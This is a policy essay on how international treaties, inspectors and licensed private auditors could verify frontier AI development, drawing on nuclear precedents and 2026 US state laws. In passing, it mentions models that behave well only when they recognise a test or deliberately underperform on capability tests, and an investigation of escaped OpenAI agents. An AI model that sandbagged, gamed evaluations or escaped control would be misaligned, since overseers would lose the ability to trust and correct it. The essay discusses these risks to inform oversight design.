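Suppose a government scores 3 if both countries hold back, 1 if both race, and 0 if it holds back while the other races. The best choice then depends on the score for racing alone. If that is 2, perhaps because an unsafe system would endanger the country that built it, a government should hold back whenever it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to do so. If racing alone scores 4, each government does better by racing whatever the other does. Inspectors can still help if they detect cheating early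 enough for the other country to start racing too, which cuts the cheat's score to 1. If the chance of early detection is *d*, cheating scores 4 − 3*d* on average, so complying scores higher once *d* exceeds one third. If racing alone scores 10, *d* must exceed about 78%.

The scores are invented, but they help explain why people disagree about an AI treaty. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) emphasise how much AI could add to a state's power. A government that expects a decisive advantage from racing needs far better inspectors than one that mostly fears an accident.

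Better inspection can also make new agreements possible. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager et al., 2025) gives the example of the 1987 treaty in which the US and the Soviet Union gave up intermediate-range missiles. New methods of verifying missiles had allowed the two governments to consider more kinds of deals.

### Belfield's four institutions

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) combines an inspectorate with three other institutions. The NPT is the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which limits the spread of nuclear weapons.

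| Institution | What it would do | How it would help the others |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic regulation | Make companies report large training runs in advance, protect their models from theft, disclose data-centre use and share test results | Produces records for inspectors to check |
| International AI Agency (IAIA) | Set common standards, monitor compliance, inspect data centres and spread the benefits of AI | Determines which states comply |
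| Secure Chips Agreement | Allow exports of the best AI chips only to states that the IAIA finds compliant | Gives states a reason to cooperate |
| Allied development project | Train the largest models in a partnership of the US, its allies and companies | Leaves fewer projects to inspect and less pressure to race |

All four would grow in stages. At first, companies would only have to notify domestic regulators of a large training run. Later they might need the regulators' approval for the run, and eventually for releasing the model. The IAIA would start by checking whether companies had published the documents they promised, then monitor chips remotely, and only later inspect data centres. The chip agreement would begin with a registry of sales and transfers, which could start with reports from six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. Belfield and colleagues estimate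 that the agreement would cover about 1 in 400,000 of all chips, so it would not affect ordinary electronics.

The chip agreement would give states a reason to accept IAIA inspection, as the NPT does for the IAEA. NPT members may supply nuclear material to states without nuclear weapons only under IAEA safeguards. The IAIO plan also uses trade as an incentive, but its examiners would judge states, whereas the IAIA would monitor individual companies and data centres. Belfield regards this difference as one of degree.

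The allied project has the least in common with existing AI policy. Belfield compares it to the F-35 fighter programme, in which allies share the costs but the US has the most control. The computers would be in the US, and the US government would probably make the final decisions after consulting its partners. Belfield argues that a training run would be harder to hide in a project with several governments and companies, and that any partner could withdraw in protest. If the project went well, chipmakers might sell it their best chips first or even exclusively, which could reduce the number of Western frontier projects from about four to one.

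That would make inspection easier but increase the risk of common-cause capture. The US government would lead the project, have great influence over the chip supply and probably be the IAIA's most powerful member. An inspector who found a problem with the project's model would therefore have to report the agency's most important backer.

Belfield also expects the IAIA to consist of US allies without China, because of general hostility, Chinese objections to US chip controls and Western fears of espionage. Such an agency could stop allies from undercutting one another, but it would not reassure the US and China about each other. Belfield suggests that the allied project could later share redacted risk assessments with adversaries and perhaps admit their inspectors. China seems unlikely to find this sufficient while the same countries are denying it chips.

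### Fixed limits instead of case-by-case approval

*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) proposes limiting computation to prevent superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). Developers would report any model that used more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations in total or ran at more than 10<sup>18</sup> operations per second. No model could exceed 10<sup>27</sup> operations in total or 10<sup>20</sup> per second.

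Officials have less room to favour a company when they enforce a numerical limit than when they judge whether a system is safe. But the limit is a crude measure of danger, since a model within it could still fail a loss-of-control test. Aguirre therefore adds licences and strict liability for the most dangerous systems.

The limit would also become less effective as developers learned to do more with less computation. Aguirre cites research on image recognition in which the computation needed for a given performance fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If frontier models improved at the same rate, after three years 10<sup>27</sup> operations would achieve what had once taken 1.6 × 10<sup>28</sup>. To keep capability capped at the same level, governments would have to cut the limit to 6.4 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, and developers would fight each reduction.

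Aguirre's plan could work without a global inspectorate, because countries could enforce the limits themselves with help from the few companies that make AI chips. For example, a chip could be built to need regular electronic permission to keep working, so that whoever grants permission could stop a model by withholding it. By default that would be the chip's seller, and American companies sell most of the best chips. China would be unlikely to accept this. Aguirre mentions a version in which several parties hold keys and a set number must agree. If five governments held keys and any three could approve a run, no single government could authorise or block one.

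Other proposals start with the two main rivals, the US and China. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a coalition led by both countries that would halt dangerous advances by restricting the scale of training and some kinds of research. They make verification central because the parties do not trust each other. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, likewise argue that states can constrain the development and deployment of frontier AI in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. These plans fit the argument for inspectors better than an alliance without China does, but they need an agreement that is much harder to reach.

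### What inspectors could check

The simplest task is to count chips. Inspectors could compare manufacturers' sales records with data centres' inventories to look for missing chips. They could then visit the data centres to check whether the listed chips are there.

Inspectors could also check a chip's location from a distance. A trusted station would send the chip a coded message and time the reply. Light travels about 300,000 kilometres per second, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. A chip in Beijing would need at least 52 milliseconds to answer a station in Frankfurt. A chip's owner could delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but could not make it seem closer without extracting the secret key that identifies it.

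Inspectors wouldn't need to examine every chip. If 1% of the chips in a large data centre have been tampered with, inspectors who examine 300 at random have a 95% chance of finding at least one tampered chip (1 − 0.99<sup>300</sup>), almost regardless of how many chips the building holds. If only 0.1% have been tampered with, the chance falls to 26%.

Checking how a data centre uses its chips is harder. Belfield describes a proposal in which an auditor sends a computing task to randomly chosen chips. A chip that doesn't finish in time may be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor learns only whether the chip is in use, so the method reveals little about the owner's work but also can't distinguish a forbidden training run from an ordinary job that the owner forgot to declare.

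To check a declared training run, inspectors would need evidence of how much computation it used and which program and data went into it. Monitoring equipment could record samples of the work, and trusted computers could later rerun some of those samples to see whether the results matched. Inspectors could use similar records to check whether a developer had tested the same model it deployed.

None of these methods would find chips that inspectors don't know about. A very large data centre is hard to hide, partly because of its electricity use. In Belfield's example, a centre with 16,000 Nvidia H100 chips draws 27 megawatts. If a developer split those chips among 160 buildings, each building would need only about 0.17 megawatts. Harack and colleagues assume that developers will be able to train models across many sites with little loss of efficiency, so they argue that verification has to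 cover small data centres as well. An accurate chip registry would help, because it would show that chips were missing even if nobody could find the buildings.

### Which checks could work soon

Harack and colleagues judged what states could verify in 2025 and what they could verify after five years of serious effort.

| Type of agreement | In 2025 | After five years of effort |
|---|---|---|
| Share knowledge about AI risks, or share AI chips | Yes, if the sender accepts the risk of misuse | Yes, with the same condition |
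| Pool resources for a joint project | Yes | Yes |
| Detect and respond to AI emergencies involving computers | No | Maybe |
| Regulate computation in data centres | No | Yes |
| Regulate weapons that use AI | To a very limited extent | To a limited extent |

The forecast is encouraging for an inspectorate that oversaw training and testing, because such a body would mostly be regulating computation in data centres. Harack and colleagues also made the deliberately pessimistic assumptions that AI methods would improve quickly, that armies and intelligence agencies would use AI for secret work, and that a treaty might have to cover even that work. But their five years begin only when governments make a serious effort. In July 2026, IFP reports, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies were still asking the US government to build the capacity to pace AI development through international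 coordination.

Satellites and spies can already give states a rough picture of a rival's data centres and power supply. But they reveal little about what the computers are doing, and checking that requires the inspected country's cooperation.

That country would want to protect its secrets, including the numbers that make up a model, called its weights. Privacy-preserving computation might allow this. According to Lawfare, one party can run an agreed program on private data and show another party the result, with evidence that it used the right program and data. Harack and colleagues suggest installing specialised monitoring hardware in data centres and building a separate data centre that both countries have examined and trust.

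Suppose a treaty requires a loss-of-control test for every frontier model. Monitoring hardware in the developer's data centre would record the model's *hash*, a short code that changes if anyone alters the model. The developer would then send an encrypted copy of the model to the jointly trusted centre, which would run the test and release only the result and the hash. If the two hashes matched, the other country would know, without learning the weights, that the centre had tested the model the developer was using.

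This would not show that the test was any good. A model might behave well only because it recognised the test, or deliberately perform badly on a test of dangerous abilities. Developers also update their models often, and every update changes the hash, so the treaty would have to specify when a model needed a new test. Inspectors would face many of the same problems as private auditors in interpreting results.

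*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) recommends combining six largely independent types of check. One relies on security features inside the chips, two on separate monitoring devices attached to them, and three on people, including whistleblowers. A state that did not trust a rival's chips could still learn something from the other checks. But many of these technologies still need to be built or thoroughly tested, and Baker, Kulp and colleagues warn that the system would need safeguards against abuse of power.

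### How the nuclear inspectorate works

The IAEA's statute came into force in 1957 and gave the agency two jobs, to promote peaceful nuclear energy and to check that states do not use its help for military purposes. Belfield wants the IAIA to have a similar dual mandate, because countries with little AI of their own may join for the benefits. But the two jobs can conflict, since strict inspection may slow the technology the agency is supposed to spread.

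A Board of Governors with 35 member countries makes most of the important decisions. The outgoing board fills the seats reserved for countries with advanced nuclear technology, and a conference of all members elects the rest. Most board decisions need a simple majority.

The statute gives inspectors broad rights of access in principle, but each country's safeguards agreement determines what they can do. The standard agreement for NPT members without nuclear weapons dates from the early 1970s. It requires a country to declare its nuclear material, and inspectors mainly check that none is missing. They can ask for a special inspection of another site, but they cannot in practice enter if the government refuses. If the board finds that a country has broken its agreement, it reports the case to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions.

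Iraq showed the weakness of checking mainly what governments declare. IAEA inspectors regularly visited its declared facilities in the 1980s. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors with much wider powers from the Security Council found a large secret programme to enrich uranium, including work at a site the IAEA had been visiting. States responded with the Additional Protocol, whose model text the IAEA's board approved in 1997. Adoption is voluntary, but countries that adopt it have to disclose more about their nuclear activities, allow inspectors into more places at short notice, and let them take environmental samples to look for traces of secret work.

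Inspectors in North Korea detected a likely violation but could not stop the country from building a nuclear weapon. In 1992 their samples suggested that the country had produced more plutonium than it had declared. The IAEA demanded access to two suspected waste sites, North Korea refused, and in 1993 the board referred the case to the Security Council. The council asked North Korea to cooperate but did not impose sanctions. A deal with the US froze the plutonium programme from 1994, but it broke down in 2002. North Korea then expelled the inspectors, announced its withdrawal from the NPT and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. The Security Council imposed sanctions only after the test.

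Iran's case shows that close inspection is valuable but depends on politics. In 2002 an Iranian opposition group revealed secret nuclear sites, and IAEA investigations confirmed that Iran had hidden important work. The IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its obligations in 2005 and reported it to the Security Council in 2006. Under a 2015 deal with six world powers, Iran limited its programme and accepted much closer monitoring. The IAEA repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the limits, but the US left the deal in 2018. Iran later exceeded the limits and reduced inspectors' access. In June 2025 the board again found Iran in breach. Israel attacked the next day, the US bombed Iranian nuclear sites later that month, and in July Iran suspended cooperation with the agency.

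An AI inspectorate would need access to undeclared sites from the beginning, because Iraq's declared facilities looked acceptable while it hid a weapons programme elsewhere. It would also need governments to respond to violations faster and more reliably than they did with North Korea. Even so, nuclear inspections have been much better than having no inspectors. Inspectors gave other governments more than a decade of warning before North Korea's first test, though a warning about an AI model might come only weeks before its developer used it.

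### How powerful states shape the IAEA

The NPT does not require the five nuclear-weapon states it recognises (the US, Russia, China, the UK and France) to accept IAEA safeguards, though they have voluntarily opened some civilian facilities. *Local detours on a narrow path* cites IAEA inspections in China as a useful precedent, because foreign inspectors work there alongside agencies that are not independent of the Communist Party. These inspections are evidence that China can accept inspectors at selected civilian sites, but much weaker evidence that China or the US would let inspectors check its most valuable military projects. An AI treaty that exempted its most powerful members in the same way would leave out most of the important AI developers.

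Powerful states also influence the IAEA through money. The US pays about a quarter of the agency's regular budget. In 1982, after a majority at the IAEA's annual conference rejected Israel's credentials, the US suspended its participation and payments for several months. The main contributors also held the agency's budget to almost no real growth from the mid-1980s until 2003, while the amount of nuclear material to inspect increased. A government that dislikes inspections can weaken them without bribing inspectors, by keeping the inspectorate short of staff.

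Board decisions are political too. In 2004 South Korea disclosed that its scientists had secretly enriched a tiny amount of uranium, some of it almost to weapons grade. The board expressed concern but did not refer the country to the Security Council. South Korea's disclosure and cooperation could justify treating it more gently than Iran. But the board's members are governments with allies and enemies, so outsiders can't be sure how much those relationships mattered.

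Inspectors also often rely on powerful countries for intelligence. The US supplied satellite images that helped the IAEA make its case against North Korea in 1993. An AI inspectorate would probably need similar help to find hidden data centres, and countries would share intelligence about rivals more readily than about allies.

A powerful state can also ignore a finding it dislikes. In March 2003 the head of the IAEA told the Security Council that inspectors had found no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons programme. The US and its allies invaded less than two weeks later, and American investigators afterwards confirmed that Iraq had not rebuilt the programme. The IAEA had resisted US pressure and reached the right conclusion, but its finding did not stop the invasion.

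### What the US and China have agreed

In November 2024 the United States and China agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The agreement was a statement of principle, with no inspectors to check compliance. *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) suggested building on it with official talks about military AI.

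Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* reports that China announced a government dialogue on AI after the US and Chinese presidents met in Beijing in May 2026, but that the US did not issue a parallel statement at the time. Before the presidents' September summit, the Center for American Progress urged them to issue a joint statement afterwards. That month, Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the US had announced a dialogue and a channel for discussing AI incidents.

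The US and China discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Donald Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front*. The Chinese account said that AI should remain under human control. The US treasury secretary also described an agreement to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America found no mention of it in the written statements released after the talks. None of these reports describes limits on training or a right to inspect data centres.

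*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), published on 24 November 2026, examines how to turn broad goals into specific claims that each country could check, and discusses verification through oversight, technical proof and infrastructure. Its twelve American, Chinese and European authors want the two countries to develop these methods in a way that both trust. Trust matters because neither country is likely to install monitoring equipment that only the other understands. The authors also acknowledge that the methods vary in maturity and need more testing and discussion with public authorities.

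This approach has some support within China. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by Tsinghua University, Dong favours tamper-evident records and cryptographic proofs that protect a model's weights. Such work makes technical talks easier to imagine, but a university researcher can't commit the Chinese government to admitting inspectors.

The official dialogue could start with less sensitive work. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) recommends limited exchanges about emerging threats and ways to test for dangerous capabilities. IFP wants the US to use the dialogue to prepare verification measures. IAPS's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* proposes technical groups for military and civilian incidents, and consultation after an incident occurs. These steps could help officials learn what evidence the other side would find convincing, though they would not verify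 compliance with a treaty.

### Is the plan too intrusive and too slow?

Governments and companies have often resisted inspectors. Soviet objections to on-site inspections obstructed arms control during much of the Cold War, and early agreements relied on satellites and other remote methods. In the 1990s the American pharmaceutical industry opposed inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention because it feared losing trade secrets. AI companies would have similar fears, and armies would have stronger ones.

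Belfield would limit inspections to the largest groups of chips and let inspectors examine random racks for tampering, without reading the models on them. Privacy-preserving checks could further reduce the risk of exposing sensitive information. These safeguards are persuasive for civilian data centres, but less so for secret military work, because a government may want to hide a project's purpose and even its existence. Harack and colleagues think verification could eventually cover sensitive computation in data centres, but they expect detailed rules for AI weapons to remain very difficult to verify.

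A treaty inspectorate could also be slow to set up. The IAEA was more than a decade old when states agreed on its standard inspections, and Belfield expects the AI institutions to take years or decades. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) suggests that rapid progress towards global governance may become politically possible only in a crisis. A treaty agreed at that point might come too late to prevent the harm that prompted it.

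Supporters reply that governments can build the tools before they agree on a treaty. A registry of chips, tested monitoring devices and a jointly trusted data centre would be useful under several agreements. If a crisis created the political will for a treaty, negotiators could use equipment that already worked. This is a good reason to fund the research now, but developers would still continue without international inspectors in the meantime. National regulation and private audits could start sooner, even if they reassured rivals less.

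### The test case

Suppose the US and China have signed a treaty, and one of them wants to use a domestic developer's model that has failed a loss-of-control test. With working verification hardware and a jointly trusted data centre, the other country could learn of the failure within days. That would be much better than waiting for the next examination of a national regulator.

If the treaty requires developers only to run the test, the inspectors would have to report that the developer had complied, even though the model failed. If it requires a passing result, using the model would be a violation. But someone has to define a pass, and both governments may have insisted on vague language because they expected to want exceptions.

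If the treaty exempted military sites, the home government could escape it by handing the model to the military, as it could under the IAIO plan. Even if the treaty covered those sites, the government could run the model at an undeclared one. Running a model usually takes far fewer chips than training it, so the site could be small. The chip registry might show that some chips were missing, but not that they were running this model.

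Suppose the inspectors detect the violation anyway. They could report it to their board, which could refer it to the Security Council, where both the US and China have a veto. If the treaty required chips with shared electronic locks, the other key-holders might be able to stop the model directly. Otherwise, the government could keep running it. Threatening to cut off its chip supply would put little pressure on either country, because American companies design most of the best chips and China may have learned to make its own.

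The rival could respond by abandoning its own restraint. If the home government expected this and valued the treaty more than the model, it might hold back. Otherwise, it could announce that it was leaving the treaty. NPT members can withdraw with three months' notice, and an AI treaty would probably need a similar clause to persuade the two powers to join.

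## Licensed private auditors under public supervision

A government can license private auditors without the agreement of rival governments, which a treaty would need. It decides what developers must achieve, approves expert firms to check whether developers have achieved it, and supervises those firms. Connecticut, Illinois and California passed laws on private AI auditing in 2026, and two federal proposals would go further.

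### Why not just hire more inspectors?

Kalkar and colleagues cite an estimate that leading developers release a new model about every two months. If a regulator took a year to write a rule, a developer could release six models in that time. Governments also struggle to hire people who can test these models, because few people have the skills and developers pay them far more than most civil servants earn.

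Private auditors can offer higher salaries than the government and change their tests as soon as they discover a new danger. Several firms can try different methods, and the good ones can spread. The government still makes the political decision about how much risk the public should accept, but it doesn't have to design every test. In *Independent Oversight Marketplace for AI*, the non-profit Fathom adds that the public doubts whether either government or industry can write and enforce good AI rules.

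### From regulatory markets to IVOs

The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, later a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed *regulatory markets* for AI in 2019. Under their plan, a government would set target outcomes and license several private regulators. Each developer would have to buy supervision from one of them. The regulators would compete for customers by finding cheaper and better methods, and the government could revoke the licence of any regulator whose customers missed the targets.

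Judging private regulators by outcomes works best when failures are frequent enough to count. With self-driving cars, a government could compare injuries per million miles under two private regulators and soon see which one was too lenient. Catastrophes are much rarer. Suppose, for illustration, that a developer has a 0.2% chance of causing one each year under a strict regulator and a 2% chance under a lenient one. The chance of five years without a catastrophe is 99% under the strict regulator (0.998<sup>5</sup>) and 90% under the lenient one (0.98<sup>5</sup>), so the government could learn little from a clean record about which kind it had licensed. It therefore also needs to examine how private regulators do their work.

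Fathom's version uses incentives instead of compulsion. A state would set safety goals after consulting the public, and license independent verification organizations (IVOs) to write technical criteria for meeting them. Developers could volunteer for verification and display a seal of approval if they passed. The state could also offer some protection from lawsuits to attract more developers. Fathom hopes this would make safety a competitive advantage. But a developer that expects to fail has little reason to volunteer, so a voluntary scheme may miss the models that most need an outside check.

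California legislators removed legal protection for developers from their bill on independent verification organizations (IVOs) before passing it. The state's Office of Senate Floor Analyses, in *SB 813* (2026), named Fathom as the bill's source. Under an early version, in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the attorney general would have approved private certifiers for three years at a time. The legal protection would have applied if someone sued over harm from a certified model. The court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the evidence showed otherwise.

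### Who does what

Fathom wants independent verification organizations (IVOs) both to write technical criteria and to apply them, which would let them respond quickly. Kalkar and colleagues would separate the two jobs, which is slower but stops an auditor from writing criteria that its customers can easily pass.

| Body | What it does | What it may not do |
|---|---|---|
| Standards setter | Sets minimum requirements for evaluations and reports | Evaluate AI systems |
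| Validation institution | Studies whether testing methods measure what they are supposed to | See findings that identify a company; it receives only anonymous, combined results |
| Designation body | Approves IVOs for particular kinds of work, reviews that work and can withdraw approval | Evaluate AI systems |
| IVO | Tests a particular system and reports what it finds | Decide which risks need regulation, approve its own staff or methods, or sell advice to companies it evaluates |
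| Arbitration authority | Makes binding decisions when an IVO and a company disagree about access | See more of the record than the dispute requires |
| Review panel | Gives a second opinion when a company disputes a finding | Include anyone involved in the original evaluation |

Suppose an IVO is evaluating a tutoring program built on a frontier model. It first records a plan that states which version it will test, how, and what evidence it needs. If the developer refuses to provide its testing records, the arbitration authority decides whether the developer must hand them over. If the records don't exist, the IVO can report that there is not enough evidence to reach a conclusion. Kalkar and colleagues insist on this option because otherwise a developer could avoid a bad result by withholding information.

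The company can then fix the problems and ask for a new test, or take its objections to the review panel. The designation body receives the full report, as does a regulator or court if the company needs to take corrective action. The public gets a shorter statement of the scope, overall result and limitations. The finding applies only to the version and use that the IVO examined. A favourable result for the tutoring program would not show that the same model was safe for screening job applicants, and a new version of the model would need another review.

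An IVO can't certify itself because an incompetent one could award itself the same certificate as a good one. Outsiders need separate evidence that its staff are skilled and that its methods work, since even a skilled evaluator learns nothing useful from a test that measures the wrong thing. Kalkar and colleagues suggest borrowing from forensic science, where laboratories can mix simulated cases into an examiner's ordinary work to test the examiner's performance without their knowledge. An accredited certification body would run such tests for AI evaluators, while validation institutions would study the methods.

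The designation body would also check some completed evaluations, chosen at random or because the stakes were high or someone had made a credible complaint. It could accept the work, require corrections or find it seriously deficient, in which case the IVO might lose its approval. The designation body need not be a government agency. Kalkar and colleagues cite ABET, a non-profit that accredits engineering degrees in the US, as evidence that a private body can do this kind of work. They also propose that companies pay into a common fund, so that no company could choose or pay its own evaluator.

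### How deep should an audit go?

A licensed auditor could do anything from reading a safety policy to monitoring a developer's computers for years. Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse of AI, unintended AI behaviour, theft or tampering, and social harms such as addiction to AI or encouragement of self-harm. For each risk, the auditor would check whether the developer's claims were true and whether its practices met its own policies, the law and industry standards.

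Under this proposal, auditors would also examine the whole company, because an accurate audit of one product can give a misleading picture of the rest. A developer's public chatbot might be safe while its staff use a more capable model with fewer restrictions. The developer might connect the chatbot to new tools after the audit, or protect it well but leave the underlying model easy to steal. Safe components can also become dangerous when combined. Auditors would therefore examine the models, the software around them, the computing hardware, and how the company makes decisions.

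Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to tell readers how much confidence an audit deserves.

| Level | Time and access | What it can reveal | What it could miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions of one system and some internal information | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out, and obvious failures of safeguards | Abilities that are hard to bring out, and any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
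| AAL-2 | At least several months; partial access to the model's internal workings, internal documents and staff interviews | Careless safety work, selective reporting of test results, and gaps between policy and practice | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample, secret training runs and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 | Several years; full access to models and authority to examine anything | Most concealment and large secret training runs | Tampering with the monitoring equipment, or collusion between several parties | Several million dollars a year |
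| AAL-4 | Continuous; tamper-evident records, surprise inspections and several independent teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small secret training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

After a three-week test, an AAL-1 auditor might report finding no evidence that a system could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. That finding is useful, but the auditor would have taken most of the company's statements on trust. At AAL-2, the auditor would repeat some of the company's own tests and check that the model it examined was the one in use. An AAL-4 audit would be thorough enough to verify an international agreement, so it would resemble a treaty inspection more than an ordinary commercial audit.

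In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-1 was already achievable and AAL-2 could be ready by mid-year. They hoped heavy investment might make AAL-3 and AAL-4 possible in 2027, but were unsure. They recommended AAL-1 for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. The six-day outside investigation of OpenAI's escaped agents in July fell short even of AAL-1 in some respects.

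The cost estimates are very uncertain, but they suggest that money is not the main obstacle for a large developer. A $1 million audit would cost 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that earns $500 million a year. Developers have more reason to resist the access that the higher levels require than the cost. Yet AAL-2 assumes that the company is not actively deceiving its auditors, which is a weak assumption when a company badly wants to release a model.

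### What American laws require

According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), Illinois was the third state, after California and New York, to impose transparency and safety duties on large AI developers. It was the first to require an annual outside audit. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a shift from disclosure to verification, since the other two states rely on developers to assess themselves and publish the results.

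| Law or proposal | Who must have an audit | How often | Who approves the auditor | Legal benefit or penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 (enacted) | Nobody | Not applicable | Government Operations Agency | A court can consider an audit, but it does not settle the case |
| California AB 1405 (enacted) | Nobody | Not applicable | Nobody; auditors register with the Government Operations Agency | The agency can remove an auditor from the register |
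| Connecticut HB 5222 (enacted) | Nobody; companies can volunteer | Not applicable | Department of Consumer Protection | Verification can support a company's defence in civil cases |
| Illinois SB 315 (enacted) | Large frontier developers | Every year from 2028 | Nobody | Fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one |
| Great American AI Act (draft) | Developers of frontier models | Twice a year | Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Auditors gain immunity from lawsuits except for wilful misconduct |
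| FRONTIER AI Act (bill) | Very large frontier developers | Twice a year | Department of Commerce | Verification becomes a legal duty |

California approves auditors but doesn't require anyone to use them. The final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) gives the Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to decide how auditors qualify as IVOs and how they lose that status. Applicants must explain their methods and how they manage conflicts of interest. They can take money from the companies they assess, but the payment can't depend on the result. The agency must also consult working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Their advice gives the agency useful knowledge, but it also gives the industry a chance to influence what counts as a competent audit.

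From 2029, AB 1405 requires auditors to register before they can sell audits of compliance with California law. Under the detailed rules in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), auditors can't examine their own work, and a firm can't assign someone who held a relevant job at the company being audited within the past 12 months. Auditors must also report any important gaps in the evidence they received. But registration mostly means supplying information, and doesn't show that the state considers an auditor good. An earlier version would have barred auditors from taking a job with the company for 12 months after an audit. The final law bars them from seeking or accepting one only while they are working on the audit, so they can still hope for a job offer soon afterwards.

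Connecticut's consumer protection department can approve up to five organisations for a pilot programme, and a policy institute must evaluate the results, according to a bill analysis by the Connecticut General Assembly (2026). Ohio legislators have proposed a voluntary licence, and Virginia has commissioned a study of whether IVOs would be useful.

Illinois requires audits but names no authority to approve the auditors. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and whose corporate group had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Each must hire a competent auditor, and neither party may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor can see any material reasonably necessary for the work, but the developer can require the auditor to read documents on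 site and take no copies. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days.

The auditor checks whether the developer has obeyed the law's rules on managing risk, including the duty to follow its own published safety framework. The developer writes that framework, so it decides which test results count as dangerous and what it will do about them. An auditor could therefore report that a company with weak standards has fully complied. The audit is still useful because it makes it harder for a company to break its promises unnoticed, but it doesn't show that the company's models are safe.

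The fines are small for companies of this size, and only the state attorney general can pursue them. According to a summary by Carahsoft, a technology vendor, the maximum for a first violation is about what Brundage and colleagues expect an AAL-2 audit to cost. The fine alone therefore gives a developer little reason to pay for a thorough audit. Bad publicity and the higher fines for later violations might matter more.

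California's designations could eventually help Illinois, because a developer could cite an auditor's IVO status as evidence of competence. But the Illinois duty begins on the same day as California's deadline for publishing its criteria, so developers may have to choose their first auditors before California has approved any.

The federal proposals would require audits by licensed auditors. The Great American AI Act, which legislators released as a discussion draft in June 2026, would also override some state AI laws. Kalkar and colleagues describe both proposals as focused on catastrophic risk. If either passed, developers would probably face more frequent checks than in Illinois, but the federal government would control who could carry them out.

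### What the EU does differently

The EU relies more on a public regulator. Its AI Act presumes that a model poses *systemic risk* if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a tenth of the Illinois threshold. The developer must test the model, including by trying to make it fail, and must reduce serious risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. These duties have applied since August 2025.

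The Act does not require an annual audit by a licensed firm. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, which calls for independent outside evaluators in many cases. The code allows exceptions, for example when a new model is similar to one the developer has already shown to be safe.

The European Commission can demand access to a model and evaluate it, either itself or through independent experts it appoints. It can also order a developer to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market, and can impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with $50 billion in revenue, 3% would be $1.5 billion, compared with $1 million for a first violation in Illinois. The Commission's sanctions are far stronger, but developers may doubt that it would use them against an important American company.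 The Commission also needs enough technical staff to judge when sanctions are warranted.

### Which audits should the government do itself?

In *Public vs Private Bodies* (2024), Stein, Gandhi and colleagues compared nine auditing systems in fields such as aviation, nuclear cybersecurity, medical software and company accounts. Public bodies tended to do more of the auditing where the possible harm was severe or uncertain, checking was expensive, and auditors needed sensitive information. Private auditors did more where there were many products or firms to check and the methods were standard. For example, American officials are closely involved in certifying aircraft but leave most testing of radio devices to private laboratories.

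Stein and colleagues turned this pattern into a procedure for AI. In their procedure, a government first asks how dangerous and uncertain the risk is, how hard it is to check, and how sensitive the information is. It then asks how many audits it needs and who has the skills or could acquire them. The answers help it decide whether officials, government-appointed experts, or auditors chosen by the company should do the audits.

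One proposal is that public bodies should be directly involved in testing for critical risks when testers need to see inside a model or handle sensitive information. Private firms could audit a company's management and most of its security, and run standard tests that need only the model's answers. The government would accredit those firms and set quality standards.

The small number of frontier AI developers weakens the claim that governments lack the staff to audit them, since a government would not have to inspect thousands of companies. Stein and colleagues estimate that a country such as the US would still need hundreds of people for audits, many of them technical specialists. That would be a large expansion for an AI institute, but a staff of that size is normal for a regulator of aircraft or medicines.

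The study describes how nine systems divide the work and assumes that effective systems match auditors to the kind of risk involved. It does not show that public audits work better, and its staffing estimate is rough. It treats public bodies as highly independent mainly because they have less reason to please the companies they audit, but they may have much more reason to please a government that wants to use the model.

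Using both public and private auditors seems better than relying on either alone. Government officials could test AI systems for the most dangerous abilities while private firms checked the rest of the company's work. Each could notice problems the other missed, as long as the government did not also control the private firms' licences and contracts.

### Does a focus on catastrophe serve developers?

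Illinois defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Kalkar and colleagues object to building IVOs around risks of this kind. They argue that this focus lets developers set the agenda and neglects more common harms, which often depend on how schools, employers and other organisations use a model. An auditor might certify that a model can't help anyone build a biological weapon but fail to notice that a company is using it to reject qualified job applicants.

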